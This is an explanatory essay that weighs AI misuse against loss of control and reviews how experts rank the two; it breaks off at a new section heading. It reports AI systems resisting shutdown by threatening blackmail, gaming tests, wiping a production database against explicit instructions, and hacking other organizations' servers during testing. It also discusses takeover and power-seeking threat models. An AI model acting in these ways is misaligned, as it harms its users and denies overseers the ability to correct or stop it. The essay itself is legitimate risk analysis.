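# Misuse or loss of control: which catastrophic danger from advanced AI is nearer, and how experts rank them

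## The two dangers and what "nearer" can mean

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe in two main ways. One is misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, for instance by having a model search a power grid's software for weak points or help with a biological weapon. The other is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people who build and run them, and those people might no longer be able to correct the systems or switch them off. In the extreme form of loss of control, called AI takeover, AI systems hold decisive power over human affairs.

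Experts disagree about which danger is nearer, and the disagreement matters in practice because the two require different defenses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts them under separate policy headings, each with its own to-do list. The list for biological misuse includes worldwide screening of commercial DNA orders and studies of how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities. The list for loss of control includes tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. Screening DNA orders and catching models that hide their abilities each address only one of the dangers, so a government with a limited budget has to decide which is more pressing. The answer depends a good deal on how it defines the two dangers and "nearer."

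### Who intends the harm

A quick way to tell the two apart is to ask who, if anyone, wants the bad outcome. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, built its safety plan around that question. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort the routes to severe harm into four areas. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. The plan has in mind a system that does at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.)

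In misuse, a user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. For example, a hacker might get an AI system's help to attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for example by giving confident answers that it knows are wrong but that pass human checking. Mistakes are harms the system causes without foreseeing them, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organizations and AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

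Shah and colleagues then set mistakes and structural risks aside. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, already makes severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well on AI mistakes. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a single developer can hardly create. That leaves the two risks that involve an adversary, either a human or an AI.

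Shah and colleagues use the word "knowingly" very broadly. It covers a model with something like an instinctive bias and a model whose training taught it that some harmful action is good, so a model can count as misaligned without having a secret plan.

DeepMind's terms also differ a little from the ones most people use in this debate. Its definition of misuse covers only harm that the developer objects to, which leaves out a government that trains its own model to attack a rival. A question about catastrophes should include that case, so it is better to define misuse more widely, as harm that a person or group deliberately causes with an AI system, whoever built it.

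Misalignment and loss of control are also different, though people often confuse them. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts and published in February 2026, gives a good example of misalignment without loss of control. An early version of a leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail, threaten and hack them. Nobody had intended that, so the chatbot was misaligned, but people could still change it or turn it off.

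Not every case can be classified by intent, since a misaligned system might, for instance, recruit a human criminal to help it escape. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, handles this by asking separately whether anyone intends the harm and whether the actor is a human, an AI system or some combination. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks are the straightforward case, in which a human intends the harm and uses a capable model as the tool.

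### Official definitions of loss of control

Officials have a fairly clear idea of what AI-assisted attacks would look like, but their several ideas of loss of control cover very different events.

Under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people have lost control when at least one general-purpose AI system is running without anyone in charge of it and getting control back would be extremely costly or impossible. This definition covers what the report calls active loss of control, in which the systems themselves undermine human control. The report separately treats passive loss of control, in which people rely so heavily on AI for decisions that they give control away.

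The European Union's definition of loss of control is much broader. It appears in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, so its definitions matter somewhat in practice. In the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, loss of control covers any risk that arises because people can no longer dependably steer a model, change it or switch it off, regardless of how long the loss lasts or how hard it is to undo.

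Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a study from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, show how much hangs on this. Under the EU wording, they argue, loss of control arguably happens already. A model that cheats to get a high score on a test is a model its user cannot reliably direct. So is the coding system that wiped an entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. Neither event comes anywhere near the definition in the International AI Safety Report, because people regained control easily. (Stix and colleagues were working from the report's 2025 edition, which spoke of "no clear path to regaining control" and left it unclear whether a very difficult recovery would count. The phrase "extremely costly" in the 2026 edition settles that it does.)

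A US bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is even broader. Its list of qualifying behavior includes a system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", which, read literally, covers many ordinary software faults.

So two people can agree about every event so far, yet one may say that loss of control is already here and the other that it is years away. Stix and colleagues suggest grading cases by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and judged 12 of them concrete enough to estimate the harm in dollars. Those 12 range from blackouts to human extinction, with four involving extinction. The resulting scale has three degrees. "Deviation" is harm below about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from the one the American government uses for a national-level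 event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great expense. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible.

Loss of control varies as much in speed as in severity. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes concerns that range from a model rapidly copying itself out of its developer's systems to a slow disempowerment of humanity. Only the severe cases are very useful for a comparison with misuse, because it would be odd to weigh a wiped database against an engineered pandemic.

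### Four meanings of "nearer"

"Nearer" most naturally means that one danger will arrive sooner. There is little doubt that misuse has come first on a small scale. Casper and Mindermann report that misuse incidents have grown "precipitously", above all cyberattacks and sexual abuse imagery, while they treat models' attempts to undermine control as early warnings of something still to come. But small incidents such as AI-written fraud are weak evidence about when, or whether, someone will kill a million people with a model's help.

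"Nearer" can also mean likelier within a fixed period, such as the next ten years. Forecasters can answer this version most easily because they can give a probability for a set deadline. The danger that becomes possible first may not be the likelier one, since it may stay improbable for decades while another quickly goes from impossible to likely.

"Nearer" can also refer to capability, meaning how close today's systems are to being able to cause the harm. By this measure, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put misuse ahead, based on evidence published before December 2025. Several developers had released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The report found that systems showed early signs of the abilities relevant to loss of control, but at levels too low to cause it. They could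 not yet evade oversight reliably or carry out long plans on their own.

Either catastrophe requires more than capability. A would-be poisoner also needs materials and a motive. Loss of control requires a system that tends to use its abilities against people, and people who deploy it with enough access to do damage. Estimating how long a capability gap will last also requires measuring how fast it is closing. According to the same report, the length of time for which AI agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision) can work on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, an eightfold shortfall would close in about 21 months.

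A planner might care most about the last meaning, which danger leaves less time to prepare. Suppose one catastrophe is two years away and its defense takes six months to build, while another is five years away and its defense takes ten years. The later one is more urgent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes something like this view of loss of control, which it says could require substantial advance preparation even though nobody knows the timing. Shah and colleagues add that if AI systems take over the research that produces better AI, progress could speed up so much that people would have very little calendar time to notice problems and react.

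The Institute for Security and Technology expects more warning. Its paper *AI Loss of Control Risk* says loss of control will most likely emerge gradually, which would leave time to intervene if somebody is watching the right indicators. Safeguards against misuse that depend on keeping a model out of the wrong hands also have a deadline. They have to be in place before the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because after that anyone can keep a copy and the developer cannot recall it.

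### Why the size of the harm matters

A ranking needs a severity threshold as well as a time period. Chin reserves "catastrophic" for widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption to the global order. "Existential risk" is narrower and refers to threats to humanity's long-term potential, most obviously extinction. Surveys use different thresholds, and changing the threshold can reverse the ranking.

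As the threshold for what counts as a catastrophe rises, misuse scenarios probably drop out faster than loss-of-control scenarios. An attack that kills a million people would be among the worst events in history, but most of the world's population and institutions would survive and could recover. A severe loss of control is harder to recover from almost by definition, because it damages people's ability to correct what went wrong. Misuse therefore tends to rank as nearer when the threshold is low, and loss of control when it is very high.

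This example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. Suppose that misuse has a 1% chance each year of killing more than a million people, and that humanity never recovers from one in fifty such events. Suppose also that loss of control has no chance of killing that many people for the first three years, because the systems are not capable enough, and a 2% chance each year after that, and that humanity never recovers from half of those events.

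The chance of at least one event over several years is one minus the product of the yearly chances that none occurs. For misuse over ten years, that is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. Loss of control has only seven dangerous years in the decade, so its total is 1 − 0.98^7, or 13.2%. The same method applies to permanent outcomes, for which the yearly chances fall to 0.02% for misuse and 1% for loss of control.

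| Invented totals | Over a million deaths: misuse | Over a million deaths: loss of control | Permanent: misuse | Permanent: loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 years | 3.0% | 0% | 0.06% | 0% |
| After 6 years | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0.12% | 3.0% |
| After 10 years | 9.6% | 13.2% | 0.2% | 6.8% |

Someone who holds these beliefs could correctly call misuse the nearer danger, because only misuse could strike in the first three years, or loss of control, because it is more likely within ten. For a million deaths, the total probability of loss of control overtakes that of misuse at about year six. For permanent outcomes, it does so within the first month of year four, and after ten years it is more than thirty times as high.

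Even "arriving sooner" is ambiguous. If the yearly rates never changed, loss of control would happen before misuse about 65% of the time, even though its risk begins later.

If the harmless period lasts five years instead of three, misuse and loss of control have the same ten-year total for a million deaths, at 9.6% each. For permanent outcomes, loss of control still leads by 4.9% to 0.2%. In this example, a modest disagreement about timing is enough to erase the lead for a million deaths, but for permanent outcomes the share of events that people could recover from matters far more than timing.

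### Four positions

Disputes over which danger is nearer mix these meanings with disagreements about the facts, and people take four broad positions. The first is that misuse is nearer, because people who want to do harm already exist and AI gives them better tools. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries less about AI wiping out humanity than about some people using it to oppress and kill others. The second is that loss of control is remote or preventable, either because AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. The third is that loss of control is as near as misuse or nearer. Some of the starkest warnings come from inside the industry, where Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimates a greater than 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade.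 The fourth is that ranking the two dangers is misleading because they are linked. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider both risks severe and argue that many current methods for making AI do what people want plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely.

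## The case that misuse comes first

People who expect misuse to come first usually argue from motive. Lingenfelter (2026), in *The Threat Does Not Need to Be Superintelligent*, points out that people already commit fraud, spy, develop weapons and attack computer systems, so AI only has to make these activities cheaper and faster. Some people clearly would like to commit mass murder, but it is an open question whether AI systems will develop the dangerous tendency to act against people that loss of control requires.

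In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring hundreds more. The cult also tried and failed to produce anthrax and Ebola, even though its member Seiichi Endo had trained in virology at Kyoto University. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, discusses the case in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). The cult had the motive but too little expertise, which a capable model could provide.

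A takeover also requires a far more capable AI than misuse does. An attacker can do much of the work personally and may need a model only for the steps that would otherwise go wrong. *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, notes that even a system that easily escaped its developer would still have to out-compete humanity to gain power over the world. The post roughly guesses that, if a developer took no special precautions against hidden misalignment, models that tripled the pace of AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of takeover. The figure rises to about 5% for models that made research ten times faster, and to 25% for models just able to do all the research themselves. On these guesses, most of the takeover risk comes from systems much more capable than an attacker needs.

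Misuse does require an AI system that obeys its user. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that nobody can carry out a long plan with a system that does not reliably do what it is told, but that a partly obedient system might be enough for a single catastrophic act. Today's models follow instructions well enough for millions of people to use them at work.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it close to certain that some of those millions of users have bad intentions. Developers have to stop every dangerous user, because an attacker needs to get through only once. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that by mid-2025 no developer had managed to prevent misuse of its models, despite a lot of effort.

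Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, make the developers' job harder still. A small amount of further training can remove the safeguards, which is why Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this form of release the most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse. Biological design tools, the programs that would help someone create a new organism, pose a related problem. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, most are open-source and have no guardrails.

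Access to dangerous AI systems is still uneven, though. In *Catastrophic AI misuse*, 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization that ranks global problems, expects large companies and governments to control the AI systems that could invent new weapons of mass destruction. Terrorists would have to steal such a system, bypass its safeguards, or wait for an open-weight model with the same capability.

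### Amodei's order of risks

The best-known statement of this order comes from Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei argues that cyber risks are already here, citing Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability showed that AI could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. He writes that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious autonomy risks, roughly what this debate calls loss of control, "may not be far behind".

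The first of these is an observation, and the other two are forecasts. The forecasts have no dates or probabilities, but their wording suggests short gaps. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had written that "powerful AI" might be only one or two years away. By that he means systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. Someone who accepts both essays should expect misuse to come first by perhaps a few years at most.

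The June order also gives little information about how large the dangers are. Amodei compares present models to cars and airplanes, which can kill many people if engineers design them badly. He reserves the comparison with nuclear materials for a later stage, "perhaps relatively soon", when AI might threaten humanity as a whole.

Amodei is not neutral, because his company, Anthropic, sells AI models and wants particular rules for them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse the company of using frightening scenarios as marketing, or of seeking rules that protect its lead. This conflict of interest is a reason to examine the argument itself and who else accepts it.

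### Ability and motive

In his January essay, Amodei first discusses autonomy, then supposes that AI systems do exactly what people want. He argues that a serious danger would remain even then, because killing on a large scale takes both ability and motive, and few people now have both.

Someone who could release a plague today is probably a disciplined molecular biologist with a doctorate and a promising career to lose. Such people seldom want to kill strangers. Those who do are more often disturbed loners who could carry out a school shooting but not build a biological weapon. Exceptions such as the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who mailed bombs and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, are rare, and their rarity has protected everyone else.

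AI could break this link by giving the loner the biologist's skill. Amodei is less worried about a model reciting facts than about one guiding an ordinary person through a process that might take weeks or months. The model would spot mistakes along the way, much as technical support helps a customer fix a computer.

Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against the theory, but Amodei attributes this to a selection effect. If an attack demands a lot of skill, the people who succeed will be skilled, even if most of those who would like to try are not. Crimes that demand little skill, such as school shootings, attract a different sort of person.

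Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people want to kill as many strangers as possible, but only one has the skill to release a plague, and that person has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing so in any year. The risk over ten years is about 1%. If AI gives the same skill to 99 of the others, and each is as likely to release a plague as the first, the ten-year risk rises to 63%. If each of the 99 is a hundred times less likely to do so, because they are impatient or disorganized, the risk rises to only 2%.

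Much of the risk therefore depends on how people who gain the ability to make biological weapons would behave. Amodei says the best objection to his view is that these weapons might not appeal to violent people. They can infect the attacker, are hard to aim at a chosen victim, take patience to make, and do not suit the military fantasies that many killers have. Methods of murder also seem to follow fashions. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, without any new technology to explain the change.

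Amodei answers that motives can shift for any reason, that ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers will put in a great deal of time and effort, and that the wish to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once". This is a good reason not to rely on attackers' lack of interest, but it does not establish whether the true figure is nearer 2% or 63%. Fashions among killers could move the figure either way, since they may ignore a new method for decades and then copy the first person who uses it.

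Attackers may also be few because building a weapon takes physical work. Lee (2026), in *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*, cites a 2025 report in which the research organization RAND concluded that turning a model's advice into a working weapon would still take specialist knowledge and laboratory skill. One of the biosecurity experts in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* made an older and stronger objection, that a language model could offer nothing that Google could not. Amodei thinks this was never quite true and was clearly false for some steps by the end of 2023. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might be doubling or tripling an attacker's chance of success in several relevant areas. A very small chance would still be small after doubling, so RAND's point holds for now, but it gets weaker as models get better at the coaching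 Amodei describes.

Amodei does not expect a biological attack as soon as one becomes widely possible. He worries about the total risk across millions of people over a few years. Any delay between the ability and an attack shortens the time by which misuse would precede loss of control. If serious autonomy risks arise soon after that ability, the first biological catastrophe might not come before them.

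### Why biology is harder to defend than computer networks

Amodei worries most about biology, even though AI is already being misused for cyberattacks. One reason is that cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people. The other is that biological attacks are harder to defend against. A contagious pathogen spreads by itself once released. Defenders have to detect it, then develop a vaccine or treatment and get it to huge numbers of people. Unless they do this extremely fast, much of the harm will already have happened. In computer security, Amodei sees at least some hope that defenders who invest enough can keep up with attackers or even get ahead.

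Cyberattacks are the misuse risk most clearly present now, but 80,000 Hours agrees that even the most damaging ones would not come close to causing extinction by themselves. One could still lead to something worse, for instance by helping a group obtain a bioweapon or by triggering a nuclear launch.

This difference is also relevant to a common objection, that defenders will have the same AI tools as attackers. The objection has some force in cybersecurity. Lee describes a model that OpenAI released to approved security professionals in August 2026. The model found previously unknown flaws in the engine that powers Chrome, and Google then fixed them.

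People defending against biological attacks can use AI too, but it may help them too late. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that faster research will first bring scientists closer to knowing how to make an extinction-level pathogen. It also doubts that models will speed up defensive work while refusing to help with weapons. Amodei wants more work on air disinfection and rapid vaccines, and accepts that such advances could one day give defenders the advantage. Until then, he thinks, safety has to depend mostly on prevention.

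Some of that prevention doesn't involve AI models. Amodei mentions an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He supports legally requiring companies to screen orders, in addition to safeguards on models. The finding is alarming, but it also means that governments could make an attack harder fairly quickly with an ordinary law. The case that misuse comes first therefore depends partly on governments not having taken such steps.

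### Specialists outside the AI companies

Several people who don't sell AI models hold some version of this view. In ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, sees no plausible path by which a model improves itself until it escapes human control. Das finds it "more plausible" that a malicious person would ask AI how to make a biological agent and then release it, and says AI could let such people do harm on an unprecedented scale.

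Biosecurity specialists also fear that AI will help people make weapons. In The Cipher Brief's *Assessing the Dangers of AI and Biosecurity*, Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, warns that AI models will make it easier to produce very dangerous biological material. He is concerned about accidents as well as attacks. Harvard's Belfer Center says the most immediate risk is that language models and open-source tools help inexperienced people overcome obstacles that once required decades of practice. It says the gravest risk is that malicious people will later use AI to design more transmissible or more lethal pathogens.

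David Relman, a biosecurity expert at Stanford University, has a more personal reason for concern. Lee recounts his story of a chatbot that explained in detail how to modify a pathogen and spread it on public transport. The chatbot's makers later added safeguards. Relman and Inglesby signed the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

This evidence shows that biological misuse is a serious danger more clearly than it shows that misuse will come before loss of control. Inglesby, Relman and the Belfer Center discuss biological risks without ranking them against loss of control. Das does rank misuse first, but partly because Das expects shortages of chips and data to slow AI progress. Someone who expects faster progress could accept everything these sources say about biology and still reject that ranking.

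Independent security experts are also divided. Schneier (2026), in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, compares people who instruct an AI to hack a system with an AI that does so on its own, without malice, while pursuing some ordinary goal. He considers both dangerous but the second worse, because people might never find out. In 2015, regulators caught Volkswagen using engine software that its engineers had deliberately written to recognize emissions tests and behave differently during them. An AI told to maximize performance and pass the test might invent the same trick, and its users would see only a good result. This is far from a takeover, but Schneier thinks it has already begun, so unintended harm may be nearer than people assume when they argue that misuse comes first.

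### Coming first and being larger

Misuse could come first and still be the smaller danger. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* judges deliberate misuse much more likely than well-meant accidents to cause a biological catastrophe that kills a substantial fraction of humanity. It leaves out AI systems that choose to use biological weapons themselves, but says this category might outweigh all the human ones. The post acknowledges that it relies on rough heuristics, but no estimate is needed to see that a hostile AI system could also use a pathogen that a terrorist could build with AI.

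Some people whose main fear is misalignment doubt that misuse deserves equal worry. They argue that if making AI systems safe turns out to be very hard, keeping them away from terrorists will not save anyone in the end. If it turns out to be easy, misuse becomes the main problem, but that is the better situation to be in. Amodei partly accepts this framing in his January essay, where he discusses misuse on the assumption that the autonomy problem has been solved. The best reply from those who put misuse first is that a terrorist with a helpful model could attack before anyone knows whether alignment is hard, and an attack in the next few years could kill millions of people either way.

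The argument that misuse comes first does not really cover the use of AI to seize power. Amodei is probably much more worried about governments and other powerful groups doing this than about individuals using AI to destroy. When weapons are easier to use than to stop, defenders have to watch the most numerous threats, which are mostly small. But seizing power takes enough strength to overcome everyone else, so for that danger the strongest groups matter most.

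But a group would need very capable AI to overpower everyone else, which removes most of misuse's head start over loss of control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reason that if a misaligned system could disempower humanity, so could a group controlling an obedient one. An AI-backed world dictatorship would therefore become possible at roughly the same time as an AI takeover, or perhaps somewhat earlier, since a government already has an army and a police force.

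## The case that loss of control is remote or can be prevented

Misuse would be the nearer danger if loss of control were decades away, or if people could prevent it whenever it became possible. These claims are separate, because someone could think that dangerous AI is fifty years off but will be uncontrollable, or expect it within five years and trust engineers to contain it. The first claim is about timing and the second is about likelihood. Most people who call loss of control preventable also say that preventing it will require action.

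Some skeptics argue that loss of control is remote, others that it can be prevented, and some argue both. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) considered superintelligence remote, but warned that building it would be extremely risky until researchers made progress on misalignment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but argue that people can stay in control. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, holds that loss of control is both remote and preventable.

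### Whether current methods can produce a dangerous system

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and has since founded a company, AMI Labs. His argument that loss of control is remote concerns large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text. In a January 2024 interview with TIME, he argued that text is not enough. A large model learned from about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, at about two bytes each. A person would need 170,000 years to read those 2 × 10^13 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes per second, so the child has taken in roughly 10^15 bytes by sight, about fifty times as much as the model.

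LeCun concluded that most human knowledge is not in text, and that language models therefore lack common sense, cannot really reason, and cannot plan beyond what their training covered. In his view, the field would have to reach something like a cat's intelligence before it got anywhere near a human's.

Many researchers shared at least some of these doubts. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported that 76% of 475 researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. Brookings relied on that survey and on signs that larger training runs were bringing smaller gains. It also said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to matching even an ordinary human technician at AI research.

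Many of the specific limits no longer apply. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and the use of tools such as search engines and calculators among the things language models were not good for. Models now do research-level mathematics and use such tools routinely. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, which takes a good deal of planning. The Brookings remark about research is also out of date. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research.

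LeCun could fairly answer that today's agents are more than the text predictors of 2024, since developers have added other kinds of training and connected the models to tools. His theory might then still be right, but it would not support the conclusion that danger is far off, because these agents already exist.

Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that in July he still considered language models a dead end. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he means a dead end on the way to superintelligence, and grants that they are useful. He may be right that they lack something essential, but a takeover might not require it. A system with a poor grasp of how objects fall could still be very dangerous if it were good enough at breaking into computers, copying itself and deceiving people.

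AMI Labs is also trying to supply what current AI lacks by building "world models", systems that learn how the world works well enough to predict what will happen next. If the company succeeds, LeCun will lose his main reason for thinking the danger remote and will have to rely on his argument that people can control such systems.

### Whether intelligent systems would seek power

LeCun also argues that loss of control is remote because intelligence doesn't imply a wish to dominate. He told TIME that the smartest people seldom want to be anyone's boss. In his view, humans who want to dominate got that drive from evolution, because we are a social species with hierarchies. Orangutans, which live mostly alone, don't have it. He argues that nobody would build such a drive into an AI system, and that nobody would buy a system that had it.

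The usual reply is that an AI system could seek power without any instinct for it. Money, computers and continued operation would help with almost any goal, so a system with an ordinary aim might seek them. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, and the comparison with orangutans does not address it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, has a much better answer. The philosopher David Thorstad separates three claims that people tend to merge:

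- Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would therefore be likely to pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The argument for an AI takeover needs the last claim on the list, but its defenders mostly argue for the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system would likewise need more than a use for power to attempt a takeover. It would have to have remarkably little objection to disempowering people, or value something else enough to outweigh that objection. Some misaligned systems would pose little threat, such as one that cares slightly too much about humans drinking green tea.

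Training might produce something worse in at least two ways. Developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. One agent, rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomato plants, learned to put a bucket over its head. Or a system may learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys for their own sake and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

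Thorstad accepts that such failures happen, but points out that many of the examples involve very simple systems. A language model understands instructions far better than the agent with the bucket did. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent machine that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumors so that it can run more trials. Thorstad proposed this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it refused for sensible moral reasons.

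That exchange is weak evidence, because a model that can explain why something is wrong may still do it. In tests that Brookings describes, Anthropic models sometimes threatened to reveal a researcher's affair if he shut them down before they had finished their tasks, though they could presumably have explained why blackmail is wrong. Thorstad also acknowledges that a system planning to disempower humanity would have good reason not to tell anyone.

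Thorstad's logical point is still sound, however capable AI becomes. Even if power would be useful to a system, it does not follow that the system would take power no matter how much that harmed us. But Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments fail to establish the claim about catastrophic power-seeking, and the claim could still be true.

A catastrophe might also require only one such system. In the version of the takeover argument that Thorstad examines, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith claims that *some* misaligned systems will seek power over people. LeCun answers that "smarter, good AIs" would take down the bad ones, as police and armies do with people. This works if the strongest systems are reliably the well-behaved ones, which is the point in dispute.

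### How quickly capability becomes power

Narayanan and Kapoor have a different reason for expecting plenty of time. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organizations to change how they work. Methods can advance very fast, but the other two steps are slow, so they expect AI's large economic effects to take decades.

Electricity is their main example. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity. Factory owners gained much only after they had rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they organized and trained workers. Self-driving cars show a similar delay in AI. The program AlphaZero learned board games in hours by playing against itself. A car can improve in a similar loop, but each round has to happen on real roads, where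 mistakes can kill people, so the process took more than twenty years.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path to loss of control into two steps. First, greater capability would have to give AI systems more power, meaning the ability to change the world around them. Then that power would have to escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step. People who fear superintelligence generally doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining power, so they try to make sure that powerful systems have safe aims.

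They think this is feasible because people can use AI too, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with its help. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If either prediction fails, especially the one about persuasion, their case for easy control becomes much weaker.

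The most serious objection is that slow adoption doesn't limit the power an AI system might take without being given it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede a similar point about human attackers in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, writing that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption. Likewise, an AI agent that breaks into a computer network doesn't have to wait for anyone to redesign a factory. Slow adoption is therefore a good argument against passive loss of control, where people gradually hand over decisions, but a poor one against active loss of control, where an AI system takes power itself.

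The 2025 essay also assumed that risks come mainly from deploying AI and much less from developing it. The incidents of summer 2026 fit poorly with that assumption. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that one of the OpenAI models involved was still in internal testing and that Anthropic's models hacked into three organizations during tests. An AI company also doesn't have to wait for hospitals or courts to change before it uses a new model in its own research.

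The essay also explicitly leaves out military AI because much of the subject is classified and works differently. That is reasonable for an essay about the economy, but the armed forces are among the places where giving AI too much power would matter most.

### How the normal-technology view has moved

Some readers adopted the idea of AI as a normal technology in August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told these new supporters that they might not have understood the idea, which had never depended on models being bad.

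By November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were putting much more emphasis on how capable models might become. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they and Rishi Bommasani announce a research organization called STABL and say they expect capabilities to "continue improving quickly." They take automated AI research seriously enough to plan regular tests for it. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had said that keeping AI under control would need no drastic policy interventions, but the three now say that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change." These statements are compatible, since the earlier one was mostly about restrictions on AI development, but their tone is noticeably less relaxed in 2026.

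Kapoor and colleagues still expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit how quickly AI has effects. AI may find new drugs quickly, for instance, but clinical trials take years. They want testing to be faster and ask how regulators could achieve this. Faster testing would probably be good for patients, but it would also weaken one of the limits on how quickly AI has effects.

They also see a widening gap between tasks whose answers a computer can easily check and open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents write research papers on their own, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the results.

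That result is consistent with METR's estimate, which covers only well-specified tasks. If AI remains unable to do open-ended research, its help with AI research could stall. But this inability is a limit on capability like the ones LeCun listed in 2024, and it may not last any longer than they did.

Progress in AI has therefore weakened some arguments that loss of control is remote more than others. LeCun's 2024 list and the Brookings commentary depended largely on things AI could not do, and it can now do many of them. Thorstad's argument and the argument from slow institutions never depended on weak models. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, usefully describes the remaining dispute by separating the direction of change from its speed and scale in predictions about automated research, superintelligence and a transformed world. Kapoor and colleagues now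 accept much of the direction but dispute the speed.

### Systems designed to obey

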